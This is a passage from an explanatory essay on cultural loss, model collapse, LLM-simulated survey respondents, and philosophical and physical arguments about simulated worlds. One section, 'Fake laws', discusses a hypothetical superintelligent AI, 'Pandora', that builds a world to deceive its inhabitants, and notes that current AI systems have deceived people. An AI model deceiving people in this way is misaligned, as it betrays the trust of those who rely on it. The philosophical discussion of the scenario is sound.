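A skill that nobody has written down survives only if somebody learns it in every generation. People without writing are therefore more like the models whose data were replaced each time than like those that kept an archive. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, the anthropologist Henrich (2004) argued that this could explain the loss of valuable technologies in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia at the end of the last ice age. He wrote that the technologies lost over about 8,000 years probably included bone tools, cold-weather clothing, fishing spears, nets and boomerangs.

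In Henrich's model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person they know of. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few learners do better, through luck or a good idea, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much the copies vary, and N is the number of learners. A larger population is more likely to produce an exceptional copy, so a larger N counteracts the losses.

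Per Square Mile's *100,000 Years of Dramatic Population Changes* (2012) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 Tasmanians in the eighteenth century. Suppose, using invented values, that β is 1 and α is 7 for a simple skill and 9 for a complex one. With 4,000 learners, the simple skill improves by 1.87 units per generation, while the complex one declines by 0.13. The complex skill would need about 4,550 people to hold steady, and the simple one only about 620. The same people could therefore get better at some things while losing others. *Demography and cultural gain / loss*, a tutorial on the model, adds that small populations are also more likely to lose skills by chance, much as the models lost "quokka".

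The model has many critics. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that it makes strong assumptions about how skill varies among learners and how selectively they choose whom to copy. If most people learn from their parents, for example, they gain little from an expert on the far side of the island. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model* argues that such models obviously contradict data from hunter-gatherer groups, whose toolkits do not depend mainly on population size.

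The Tasmanians may also have given up some skills by choice. People may stop catching fish because other food takes less work, or stop making bone tools because a warmer climate requires less sewing. Henrich's formula shows how isolation could destroy skills, but the Tasmanian evidence is too ambiguous to show that it did.

Even if Henrich is right, his mechanism would hardly threaten a sealed AI that stores its knowledge in files. A computer can copy a file without error, so α is zero and even a single learner loses nothing. The AI would be at risk only if it discarded its files and relearned everything from its own output.

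### A checker with a wrong belief

A Tasmanian could test a spear by trying to hit something with it, but a model that trains on its own text has no such test unless somebody provides one. In practice, developers rarely use artificial text without filtering it, for instance by running the code it contains or using a stronger model to reject bad answers.

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested such filtering in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*. They trained an image model on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. The digits degenerated badly without a filter, but when a checker rejected poor ones, they became sharp and looked about as good as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real digits in the collection.

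This does not violate the data-processing inequality, because the checker supplied information from outside. Each yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, but a model can receive millions of verdicts.

The checker's errors limit how much the model can improve. Yi and colleagues showed mathematically that, for linear models, repeated filtering eventually moves the model to the centre of what the checker considers plausible. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10, a model trained on little data starts with an estimate of 8, and the checker accepts answers near 11. Retraining first improves the estimate by raising it towards 10, then makes it worse by pushing it past 10 until it settles at 11. The final estimate is closer to the truth than the first, but further filtering will not bring it back to 10.

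A model trained to satisfy a checker of essays or medical advice will learn the checker's opinions. Self-play in chess avoids this problem because the rules determine the result of every game.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

Chalmers suggested surrounding an AI with other intelligent systems, and language models can already play the part of people. Market researchers and social scientists have started to use them as cheap survey respondents, which has produced a good deal of evidence about how well they imitate people.

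In the most ambitious attempt, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for around two hours each. The participants then answered a long social survey, took a personality test and played games for money. Two weeks later, they repeated all three. The researchers gave each interview transcript to a language model and asked it to answer as that person.

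Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that the original simulations matched participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. Park and colleagues have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5 and added comparisons that make the result easier to judge:

| Source of the survey answers | Agreement with the participant |
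|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same participant two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving everyone the most common answer would score 75% on the measure that produced the 85%. But the interviews helped, and the best simulations closed about two-thirds of the gap between that method and the participants themselves. In the games, these simulations did no better than guessing that everyone would behave like the average participant.

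The simulations improved because they drew on interviews in which real people talked about themselves. The interviews contained explicit answers to about one in ten survey questions, and enough evidence to infer the answers to about four in ten more. Simulations built only from a person's age, race and politics lacked this information, and were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

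In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results on new questions. They built "digital twins" from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged only 0.20. On average, the twins were hardly more accurate than simulations given only basic demographic facts. The twins' estimate of a group's average answer was about as good as asking ten real people.

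Park's simulations may have done better because the survey questions were closer to what the interviews covered, or because the newer model is more capable. Either way, a model given 500 facts about a person may still predict another fact about them poorly.

### Too alike, and too different

Simulated people often agree with one another far more than real people do. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared simulated Singaporeans with real ones on moral questions. On average, the standard deviation of the simulated answers was only 23% to 24% of the real one. On whether it is acceptable to avoid paying a bus fare, the real standard deviation was 1.66, while two methods of simulation gave 0.38 and 0.12. Simulated opinions about homosexuality were an exception, with about two-thirds of the real standard deviation, perhaps because people write about that disagreement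 so often.

The loss is sometimes less severe. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), language models kept 84% to 85% of the variety, while a conventional statistical method kept only 72%. This suggests that much of the problem comes from prediction itself. If 70% of a group would answer yes, the best single guess for each member is yes, so a simulation that always makes the best guess will contain nobody who says no.

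A lack of variety also makes bad estimates look reliable. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) used voters simulated by GPT-3.5 to estimate how American partisans felt about various groups. The resulting ranges should have contained the true average about 85% of the time, but did so only 3% of the time, because the simulated voters agreed closely on the wrong answer.

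Simulations also exaggerate the differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in how much confidence real Americans have in banks, but up to about 67% in one model's answers. The models had apparently learned what a typical conservative or liberal should think and applied it to nearly everyone with that label. More capable models did not reduce the problem. A company using the simulations to decide which group to target would have picked the wrong one in about half of the American cases.

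A simulation can have too little variety overall and still put conservatives and liberals much too far apart, if it makes the members of each group nearly identical. An AI that grew up among such people would meet many stereotypes and very few individuals who defied them, although those individuals are often the ones who change a culture.

### Opinions that do not move

Real cultures change. In 1996, 70% of Bangladeshis in the World Values Survey said that army rule was a very bad way to govern their country, but by 2018 only 39% did. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six language models could reproduce such changes. The study collected 10,360 pairs of results, each for the same question in the same country in two different years, and had the models predict the answers for both years.

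The models often predicted one year's result about right. But where opinion had shifted noticeably, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's real result in 80% to 87% of cases, and each was closest to its own year's result in only 9% to 15%. Naming the year in the question made little difference overall.

These surveys ended in 2022, so events after the models' training don't fully explain the errors. The training data probably included a great deal about both periods, yet the models still blended them together. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found something similar with annual surveys of computer security staff from 2017 to 2025. Simulated answers matched the real ones poorly in every year, and the match was no worse for years after the models' training data ended.

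The 2024 American election provides a test with news that arrived late. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) used predictions that researchers had collected from several models almost every day during the campaign. All nine usable model versions overestimated how many people had a favourable opinion of Kamala Harris. The middle prediction was about 60%, some 10 to 15 percentage points above the polls.

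Outdated information can't easily explain this, because Harris was less popular before she became the candidate in July, so models that relied on old polls should have guessed too low. Giving the models internet search did not reliably help either, so access to the news is evidently not enough if a model handles it badly. These models were from 2024, and newer ones may use search results better.

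Sometimes a simulated population seems to resemble a more recent society than the one researchers asked about. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) found that simulated Koreans used generative AI much more than real Koreans had in the survey year. Comparing them with a later survey removed most of the error.

All these failures concern what models know about a changing world, and better methods could correct many of them. But whatever the method, a model that gets no new input can't learn about a war that starts tomorrow or a joke that somebody invents next week. It could guess that there will be wars and jokes, and might even guess some details, but it couldn't find out which guesses had come true.

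### What a simulated culture could replace

Suppose the designers of a sealed world give its AI a large library and fill the world with simulated scholars. The library can replace most of culture's past findings, and it will not decay as long as nobody overwrites it. But it will lack whatever people know and have never written down, such as how a good nurse notices that a patient is about to get worse.

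Simulated scholars could also correct some errors. One might find a gap in another's proof, and a proof checker could settle the matter. Scholars that all came from the same language model would be less useful, because they would tend to make the same mistakes, just as both sides shared KataGo's blind spot in self-play. Designers could use several models, but if those had all learned from the same library, nobody in the sealed world could correct an error that every book contained.

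Whether the scholars could discover anything new depends on the subject. They could produce new mathematics, new games and perhaps good novels, so Heylighen's prediction of general stagnation does not follow from model collapse. They could also notice a connection between two old experiments that every earlier reader had missed, but they could not report the result of an experiment that nobody had done.

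## Inhabitants of a simulation: what they would get wrong about mind and matter

An AI that grew up in a sealed world with a human library could read that people think with their brains. Without the library, it would have to look inside heads, and what it found would depend on how the designers wrote the program.

Chalmers (1990), in *How Cartesian Dualism Might Have Been True*, imagined a simulated world whose designers left brains out. Many artificial-life programs have one set of rules for the surroundings and another for how the creatures behave. In his thought experiment, the creatures evolve until they are rational and take up science. They work out laws of physics from regularities in how things move, then ask whether the same laws govern their own thoughts. The laws do not, because each creature's thinking runs as a separate program. If the creatures looked inside their heads, they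 would "just find an empty box".

### Why they would believe in souls

When one of these creatures sees a berry and reaches for it, the computer might do three things:

1. The physics program works out what light reaches the creature's eyes and sends the result to the mind program as a list of numbers.
2. The mind program compares the numbers with its memories and sends back a command, such as "raise the right arm".
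3. The physics program moves the arm.

A scientist in that world could follow the light into the eye and see the arm rise a moment later, but would find nothing connecting the two. The scientist could reasonably conclude that something outside space receives what the eyes detect and then moves the body. René Descartes held a similar view, which philosophers call Cartesian dualism. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked him how an immaterial soul could move a body, and many philosophers still think he had no good answer. In the simulated world the answer is easy, because one program sends the other a message.

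Chalmers concluded that dualism is less outlandish than people suppose. He was right that it could be true somewhere, but that is no reason to believe it is true of us. Surgeons do find a brain in the human skull, and damage to it changes how people think.

Better instruments would not help the creatures find what does their thinking. A simulated microscope shows only what the physics program has stored, and that program stores nothing that thinks inside a head. The creatures could still do good psychology by measuring how long decisions take and what people forget, and they might eventually predict everything the mind program does. But many different programs, on many kinds of machine, could behave the same way, so accurate predictions would not tell the creatures which one was running. Each more careful search of a head would also seem to confirm dualism, so the creatures would probably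 become more confident of it as their science improved.

The creatures would be right that two sets of laws are at work and that their thinking happens nowhere in the space they can explore. They would miss that both programs run on one machine, perhaps taking turns on the same chip. An engineer in the host world would see only electric charges moving through circuits. So the creatures' dualism is true if "physical" means "part of the world we can observe", but false if dualism means that mind and matter are ultimately different kinds of stuff.

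### A brain that controls nothing

Designers could also mislead the inhabitants in the opposite direction. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) considers people whose real brains lie in tanks while they experience a simulated world, as in the film. Doctors in the simulation will sometimes open a skull, so the designers could put a simulated brain there that receives the same inputs as the real one. If the two brains start in matching states and nothing random happens, they will always match.

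The designers must then decide which brain moves the simulated body. They could use only the real brain's commands, only the simulated brain's, or an average of the two. The body would behave the same way in each case. Neuroscientists in the simulation would find a brain whose activity perfectly predicted what its owner did, and would conclude that it controlled the body. If the designers had used only the real brain's commands, this conclusion would be false, and no experiment on the simulated brain could reveal the mistake.

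In a third kind of simulation, the computer simulates the inhabitants' brains along with everything else, and the inhabitants think with those brains. Neuroscientists there would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and they would be right, provided that a computation can produce a mind. Chalmers expects this design to be more common because it doesn't require anyone to maintain tanks.

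### Could a brain in a vat say what it is?

Hilary Putnam argued in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) that brains that had always been in a vat could not correctly think that they were in one. His argument depends on how words get their meaning. In an earlier thought experiment, he described a planet just like Earth, except that its lakes are filled with XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but is not H₂O. People there call it "water", and their word refers to XYZ even if they know no chemistry and everything seems to them just as it does to us.

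According to the *causal theory of reference*, a word such as "water" refers to the kind of thing that has, in the right sort of way, caused people to use it. The causal connection can be indirect. A schoolchild can talk about Julius Caesar because speakers have passed his name down from people who knew him.

Applied to the vat, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A word can refer to brains or vats only if its use has a suitable causal connection to brains or vats.
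2. A brain that has always been in a vat uses the word "brain" because of pictures and sounds that a computer produces. It has never seen a real brain, or heard from anyone who has.
3. Its word "brain" therefore does not refer to real brains, and its word "vat" does not refer to real vats. At most, they refer to simulated ones, or to the parts of the program that produce them.
4. When it thinks "I am a brain in a vat", it therefore thinks something like "I am a simulated brain in a simulated vat". That is false, because it is a real brain in a real vat.
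5. Someone who is not in a vat also thinks something false with these words. So nobody can ever think them truly.

The real vat affects the brain by keeping it alive, which could be an objection to step 2. But the vat supports every thought equally and has no special connection to the word "vat". *Brains in vats, causal constraints on reference and semantic externalism* (2016) points out that the argument needs only the requirement in step 1, not a complete theory of what words refer to. This makes the argument harder to reject, because some philosophers who dislike Putnam's wider view of meaning accept that requirement.

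A common objection to Putnam's argument is that it only moves the doubt from the world to the meaning of our words. If we cannot tell whether we are in a vat, we apparently cannot tell whether our word "tree" means trees or bits of a program. *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference* (1992) holds that the causal theory need not have this consequence, but that Putnam cannot avoid it, given how he argues for the theory.

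The argument also has large exceptions. Someone who grew up in the ordinary world and went into a vat last night still means real brains by "brain", and could truthfully say, "I am a brain in a vat." An inhabitant that learned its language from human books might also refer to real brains, because the people who wrote the books had seen real brains. Putnam avoided this by supposing that the vat and its machinery had come about by chance, without designers. *Brains in a Vat* adds that he says little about scenarios in which a person is deceived about only some things.

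Chalmers has a simpler reply to the argument. Unlike "water", words such as "friend", "philosopher" and "computer" do not seem to depend on what a thing is made of. People would call any machine a computer as long as it computed. So an inhabitant could correctly think, "My experiences come from a computer simulation," even if it could not think about vats. But it could describe its situation only in these general terms, and would have no word for silicon unless its own world contained some.

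### Tables made of bits

Chalmers argued in 2003 that a lifelong inhabitant of a simulation is correct when it believes that it is sitting at a table in the sun, because the table exists and is made of bits. It may seem more natural to say that the inhabitant is wrong about almost everything, since the host world may contain only a computer in a dark room.

Chalmers reached this view by breaking the idea that we are in such a simulation into three claims. The first is that computation underlies physics, much as physics underlies chemistry. The second is that beings outside our space and time created our world, and the third is that our minds are also outside our space and time but interact with our world. Many religious people believe the second, Descartes believed something like the third, and a few physicists have taken the first seriously. Someone who accepted any one of these claims would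 not decide that tables do not exist, and he thinks that accepting all three should not lead to that conclusion either.

Chalmers replies to the dark room objection that the surroundings of a person's mind need not be the surroundings of the person. If Descartes were right about souls, an angel might notice that no sunlight fell on a person's soul, but this would not show that the person was wrong to think it was a sunny day. An inhabitant's word "sun" refers to the thing in its own world that warms its face, so its belief about the sun can be true. Chalmers agrees with Putnam about what the words mean, though he does not rest his case on the causal theory.

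A simulated storm makes nobody wet in the host world, as a critic might point out, but it does wet simulated people, in whatever way anything gets wet in their world. Chalmers calls this position *simulation realism* and defends it at length in his 2022 book *Reality+*. In the Carnegie Council interview *How Real is Virtual Reality?*, he describes the tables and planets of such a world as digital entities that depend on computation "perhaps in another universe up".

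### Why structure might be enough

Simulation realism is based on *structuralism*, the view that physics describes how things are related and how they affect one another, but not what they are in themselves. Physicists can say how strongly two electrons repel each other at any distance, but not what charge is apart from what it does. Similarly, anything that moves diagonally and follows the other rules for a chess bishop can be one, whether it is a piece of ivory or a number in a computer's memory.

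Chalmers, in *Précis of Reality+*, sets out the argument roughly as follows:

1. Our physical theories are about structure.
2. If we live in an unsimulated universe, these theories are true.
3. A simulation of that universe has the same structure.
4. Therefore, if we live in the simulation, the theories are still true.

"Structure" in step 3 must include what would have happened if things had been different. A film of a billiard game shows the balls in the right places at the right times, but moving a ball in one frame would not change the later frames. In a simulation, moving a ball would make the other balls roll differently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus agreed that most of the inhabitants' beliefs would be true, but thought they would be wrong to believe that germs cause disease. Chalmers answers that simulated germs really cause simulated disease, because changes in one part of the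 computer cause changes in another.

Space is harder to account for. Two cups may stand next to each other on a simulated table while the computer stores them in chips at opposite ends of a building. The philosopher Terry Horgan holds that we are directly aware of what being next to something is, and that nothing in the computer matches it. Chalmers, in *The Simulation Hypothesis*, compares space with colour. Apples seem to be covered in a simple, glowing redness. Physics found nothing like that on their surface, but people are still right to call apples red, because they mean whatever property makes apples look that way. Relativity has already shown that space is not quite as it seems, because two observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the length of a ruler and both be right.

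Christopher Peacocke's counterexample is a world with two spatial dimensions in which sounds affect one another only if they are close in pitch. Pitch then helps determine which things can affect one another, as distance does for us, but it does not seem to be a direction in space. Chalmers replies that if pitch had also always caused our experiences of height, we would say we had discovered what height is. This reply is plausible, but it relies on how things affect our experience as well as how they affect one another.

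Chalmers is a structuralist about physical objects but not about conscious experience. He thinks a simulated table is a table if it has the right structure, but he does not think structure alone guarantees that a simulated friend is conscious. Grace Helton argues that simulators might deliberately fill a world with people who behave normally but feel nothing, perhaps to avoid causing suffering. Chalmers doubts that this is possible but cannot rule it out. The only conscious inhabitant of such a world would be right that there were tables and chairs, but would wrongly believe that the people it loved were conscious.

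Inhabitants also could not learn what the host world is made of from the structure of their own, because a program can run on many kinds of hardware, perhaps including some that could not exist under their laws of nature. If they believed that electrons were the most basic things in existence, they would be wrong. But Chalmers writes that "it is because we demand so little that we know so much," and notes that few everyday beliefs are about such matters.

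### Imperfect simulations

All of this assumes that the simulation covers the whole universe in full detail, and that its inhabitants have always lived there. Chalmers accepts that other simulations would mislead people more:

| Situation | Beliefs that would be true | Beliefs that would be false |
|---|---|---|
| A whole universe, simulated from its beginning | Nearly all everyday beliefs | Some about what ultimately exists |
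| A world created yesterday, with its inhabitants' memories already in place | Most about the present | Most about the past |
| An ordinary person put into a simulation yesterday | Most about the past | Most about where they are now |
| One simulated city with nothing beyond it | Most about the city | Most about the rest of the world |
| A world of large objects with no atoms | Most about tables and hills | Those about atoms |

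The second and third cases give opposite results because words and memories depend on a person's history. Someone from Tucson who spends a night in a simulated casino wrongly thinks she is in the real Las Vegas.

An inhabitant of the last world in the table could do chemistry without discovering that the atoms were missing, as long as the program made up suitable results whenever someone used a microscope. The inhabitant would be in much the same position as a physicist in a virtual laboratory from 1910, except that the designers of the inhabitant's world would have known what they had left out.

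### How small might the world be?

In 2024 *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* published a symposium on Chalmers's *Reality+*. In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) puts the chance that we are in a simulation at only about 0.1% to 1%, while Chalmers had put it at about 25%. But if we are in one, Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to be confident that it is large. The simulators might want to simulate only one city. They could show people at its edge a false view of what lies beyond, send the residents invented news, and give returning travellers memories of trips they never took. If anyone noticed a contradiction, the simulators could edit that person's memory.

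Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, asks where the false memories would come from. If he remembers a long video call with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of it. Chalmers would notice a crude program, so the simulators would need one good enough to amount to a simulation of Schwitzgebel. They would also need to simulate the people Schwitzgebel talks about, and before long they would be simulating most of the earth.

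This point about consistency is strong, but weaker than it looks. Chalmers would notice if the Schwitzgebel on the screen contradicted the one he had met in New York. But if everyone in the city had always been talking to simplified Californians, he could not tell, because he would have no real ones to compare them with.

Chalmers also argues from numbers. Suppose simulators run a million worlds containing one person each and one world containing a billion. Then about 99.9% of simulated people live in the large world, and someone who knew only that they were simulated should expect to be there. Schwitzgebel accepts the reasoning but doubts the figures, because small simulations need far fewer resources. With ten billion one-person worlds for each large one, about 91% of simulated people would be alone. Nobody has any evidence about the real ratio. Chalmers allows at least a one-in-ten chance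 that a simulation containing us would be small.

### Can inhabitants trust their memories?

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, rejects the possibility that we are simulated more firmly. He sees little reason for anyone to build simulated worlds in large numbers, and doubts that a program could have experiences like ours. He thinks experience in a brain probably depends on both individual nerve signals and slow electrical rhythms across many cells. A neuron that fires a moment later can become part of a different pattern. A computer could calculate these rhythms without producing them, much as a weather program calculates wind without producing any.

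Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so no human mind can depend on perfect timing, and that parts of a computer also affect one another in real patterns. He and Godfrey-Smith disagree about which patterns matter for consciousness. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a purely simulated person would have no experiences to be mistaken about, though a program could still collect evidence and draw the wrong conclusions from it.

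One objection is that anyone who suspects that hidden agents run the world should also suspect that those agents wrote their memories. In the film *Dark City*, for example, strangers rearrange sleeping people's memories. Chalmers answers that someone who accepts simulation realism can suspect they are in a simulation without doubting their memory. Godfrey-Smith (2024), in *Simulation Scenarios*, agrees that they can, but asks what reason they would have to trust memories that unknown agents control.

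Godfrey-Smith's position seems stronger here. Simulation realism implies that memories of a simulated childhood are true if the computer simulated that childhood, but it doesn't imply that the computer did so. Chalmers reasonably treats tampering with minds as a separate problem that could arise without a simulation, but it is a much more serious worry for someone who already believes that their world has an operator.

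### Fake laws

In *Illusory world skepticism*, Schneider imagines a superintelligent AI called Pandora that creates a world in order to deceive its inhabitants. Pandora gives it an invented history and laws of nature as unlike those of the host world as possible. Schneider accepts that the objects in this world are real, but says the inhabitants still live in an illusion. Pandora's world differs from simulations whose makers aim for accuracy, such as climate models or the simulations of particle collisions at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

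Chalmers denies that giving a simulated world different laws from the world outside is enough to deceive its inhabitants, though Pandora may have intended it to. Their beliefs are mainly about their own world, and its laws are the ones Pandora gave it. They know nothing about the laws outside, but need not have false beliefs about them.

Chalmers is surely right about everyday beliefs. A cook in Pandora's world who thinks that water boils when heated is not mistaken. Physicists are more likely to be wrong, because they often make claims about everything that exists. If a physicist there says that nothing anywhere can travel faster than light, and things in the host world do, her claim is false. She could make it true by adding "in this universe", but she would have no particular reason to.

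Schneider also argues that Pandora is more than a fantasy. Many planets are billions of years older than the earth, so the most advanced civilisations may consist of superintelligent AIs, and today's AI systems have already deceived people. But the ages of planets are just the kind of evidence Pandora would have faked. Although Pandora remains possible, if we are in an illusory world, we can't learn from astronomy who built it, and Schneider's evidence for taking Pandora seriously would be worthless.

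### Which inhabitants would learn our physics?

Suppose people on earth run two simulated solar systems. In the first, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, as ours does to a very good approximation. In the second, it weakens with the distance to the power 2.1. If gravity weakens as 1/rⁿ, the time T that a planet takes to go round its star on a circular orbit of radius r follows

T² ∝ rⁿ⁺¹

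In the first world, a planet four times as far out as another takes 8 times as long to orbit. In the second, it takes about 8.57 times as long. Astronomers in both worlds could measure this ratio, work out their world's law, and use it to predict eclipses. By Chalmers's standard, both groups would have true beliefs about their own planets. But only the first group would have learned how gravity works in the host world.

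Neither group of astronomers could tell which one it was. Every observation the first astronomers make agrees with the inverse-square law, but none is of the host world, so they cannot tell whether the host world follows the law too. A message in the sky saying "These laws are ours" would not settle the question, because the designers could put the same message in both worlds.

Inhabitants would have little basis for assuming that simulators usually copy the laws of their own world. Historians might well copy them to recreate their own past. But when Godfrey-Smith asked why anyone would simulate whole universes, Chalmers suggested that scientists might want to compare many universes with different laws. If they ran one copy and 99 variations, each with the same number of inhabitants, only 1% of the inhabitants would be studying the host world's physics. Inhabitants would also base their ideas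 about what simulators usually do on the programmers in their own world, who may be nothing like the ones outside. Physical tests might one day reveal a flaw in a simulation, but inhabitants who discovered that they lived in a computer would still not know how gravity worked outside it.

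## Looking for signs of a simulation from inside

Physicists who simulate the inside of a proton usually represent space and time as a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what we would notice if somebody had simulated our universe in the same way. Today's simulated regions are only a few millionths of a nanometre across, but the three physicists expected that, with enough computing power, their descendants would try to simulate molecules, cells and eventually people.

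### What a grid would do to cosmic rays

Suppose neighbouring grid points are a distance b apart. A wave needs at least two points per wavelength, one for the crest and one for the trough, so no wave can be shorter than 2b. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum is Planck's constant h divided by its wavelength. The most momentum it can have along any axis of the grid is therefore

p = h/2b = πħ/b

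where ħ is h/2π. Particle physicists use units in which ħ and the speed of light both equal 1, so they write this limit as π/b.

A grid also changes how energy depends on momentum. In ordinary physics, the direction in which a photon travels makes no difference to its energy. On a cubic grid, its energy E would obey

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are its momentum along the three axes. The highest possible energy is then 1.76/b for a photon moving along an axis, but 2.63/b for one moving along the long diagonal of a cube. At low momentum the difference almost vanishes. For two photons with momentum of 0.001/b, one moving along an axis and the other along a diagonal, the energies would differ by about 3 parts in 100 million. Anyone looking for a grid should therefore look at the most energetic particles available.

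Those are cosmic rays, which reach the earth from space. In 1991 a detector in Utah recorded one with about 3 × 10²⁰ electronvolts (eV), or roughly 50 joules, the energy of a baseball moving at 90 kilometres an hour. Such particles are extremely rare. One likely reason is that very energetic protons lose energy when they collide with the faint microwave radiation that fills space, left over from the early universe. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilisations, gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ eV as the energy at which this loss becomes significant. Physicists call this threshold the GZK cut-off, after Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin.

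A coarse grid would have stopped cosmic rays at lower energies than the ones we observe. Since they reach about 10²⁰ eV, which is 10¹¹ GeV, Beane and colleagues concluded that

1/b ≳ 10¹¹ GeV

The grid points can therefore be no more than about 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton.

This limit was much stricter than the others they tried. In 2012, for example, the measured magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, disagreed slightly with theory. A grid with 1/b of about 3.6 × 10⁷ GeV could have explained the difference, but it would have been thousands of times too coarse to fit the cosmic-ray data. Newer theoretical calculations, which themselves use grids, have removed most of the disagreement.

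### What a result would show

If the spacing were close to the limit, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive more often from certain directions, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube. Unevenness alone would not be enough evidence, because cosmic rays already arrive somewhat more often from one side of the sky than from the other. This is presumably because their sources are unevenly spread and magnetic fields bend their paths. A cubic pattern would be much harder to explain that way.

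Even so, it would be evidence of a grid, which could exist without a programmer because space itself might be grainy. Beane and colleagues also mention theories in which a field with a preferred direction fills all of space, which would make some directions special without any grid.

Finding no pattern would show even less, because collisions with the microwave radiation would keep protons from reaching the energy needed to reveal a grid much finer than the limit. The test can therefore detect only a narrow range of spacings.

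The test's main weakness is its assumption that the simulators compute as we do. Beane and colleagues supposed that our universe is an early simulation that uses the method requiring the least computing. Physicists already add corrections that hide many of a grid's effects, though not the limit on momentum, and the team concedes that probably only the very earliest universe simulations would lack these corrections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2003 paper began much of the modern debate about whether we are simulated, says in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025) that it would be wildly wasteful to cover the whole observable universe with a uniform grid. He expects simulators to produce detail only where somebody looks, and to fake an instrument's readings if they need to.

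For example, suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that we are simulated, and that one simulated universe in 100 would show a cubic pattern. If no unsimulated universe would show one, a thorough search that finds nothing should lower the estimate only to about 19.8%. If one unsimulated universe in 10,000 would also show the pattern, finding it should raise the estimate from 20% to about 96%. But if the pattern were equally common in simulated and unsimulated universes, finding it should leave the estimate at 20%.

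### Would a simulation need too much energy?

Two papers from 2025 try to show that we cannot be in a simulation at all. Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, starts from the physics of computing. Erasing one bit at temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. There is also a limit on how much information a region of radius R and total energy E can contain:

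I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

where c is the speed of light. Vazza multiplied the two to estimate the least energy needed to set up a simulation, assuming a computer as cold as empty space, about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero.

| Simulation | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Minimum energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| The earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² |
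| The earth in less detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ | 4.3 × 10²⁸ |

The visible universe contains about 2.7 × 10⁷¹ joules, too little for a universe like ours to simulate another one in full. Simulating the earth in full detail would require converting a whole cluster of several hundred thousand stars into energy. A less detailed simulation of the earth looks feasible, since it would need only as much energy as the sun radiates in about two minutes.

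That simulation would run too slowly. Vazza chose the level of detail because detectors have recorded neutrinos, particles that can cross the whole planet, with energies of about 10¹⁷ eV. To capture the tiny wavelength of these neutrinos, the program would have to advance in steps of about 4 × 10⁻³² seconds. Even a black hole, which Vazza treats as the fastest possible computer, would need more than a million years to simulate one second.

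That figure depends heavily on the size of the time step. If steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds were enough, simulating one second would take a few hours at most. Vazza calculates that the simulation could still use as much power as a quasar, one of the brightest objects in the universe.

Bostrom replies that a simulation only has to convince the people in it, so it can leave out the earth's interior until somebody measures it. Edge and Brown (2026) responded to Vazza in a published commentary. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, their popular account of it, compares such a world to a video game, which does not calculate the molecules in its walls. Vazza had anticipated this objection. Like Chalmers, he argued that a shared world needs a consistent model behind it, and he thinks experiments would soon make this model as demanding to compute as his simulated earth. Edge and Brown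 object that he asserts this without showing it.

A simulator could probably fake distant stars and the earth's core without computing them in full detail. Machines are harder to fake, because many depend on microscopic events that nobody watches. A phone contains billions of transistors, and its owner may later check its answers by another method. A simulator could skip the transistors but would still have to get the answers right. Bostrom allowed for this exception in 2003.

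Inhabitants could also learn a little about the host world. If they are simulated, the host computer must be able to produce the results of every calculation they have checked, unless somebody has tampered with their records or memories. Bostrom notes that they would also know that the host world permits simulations and contains at least one.

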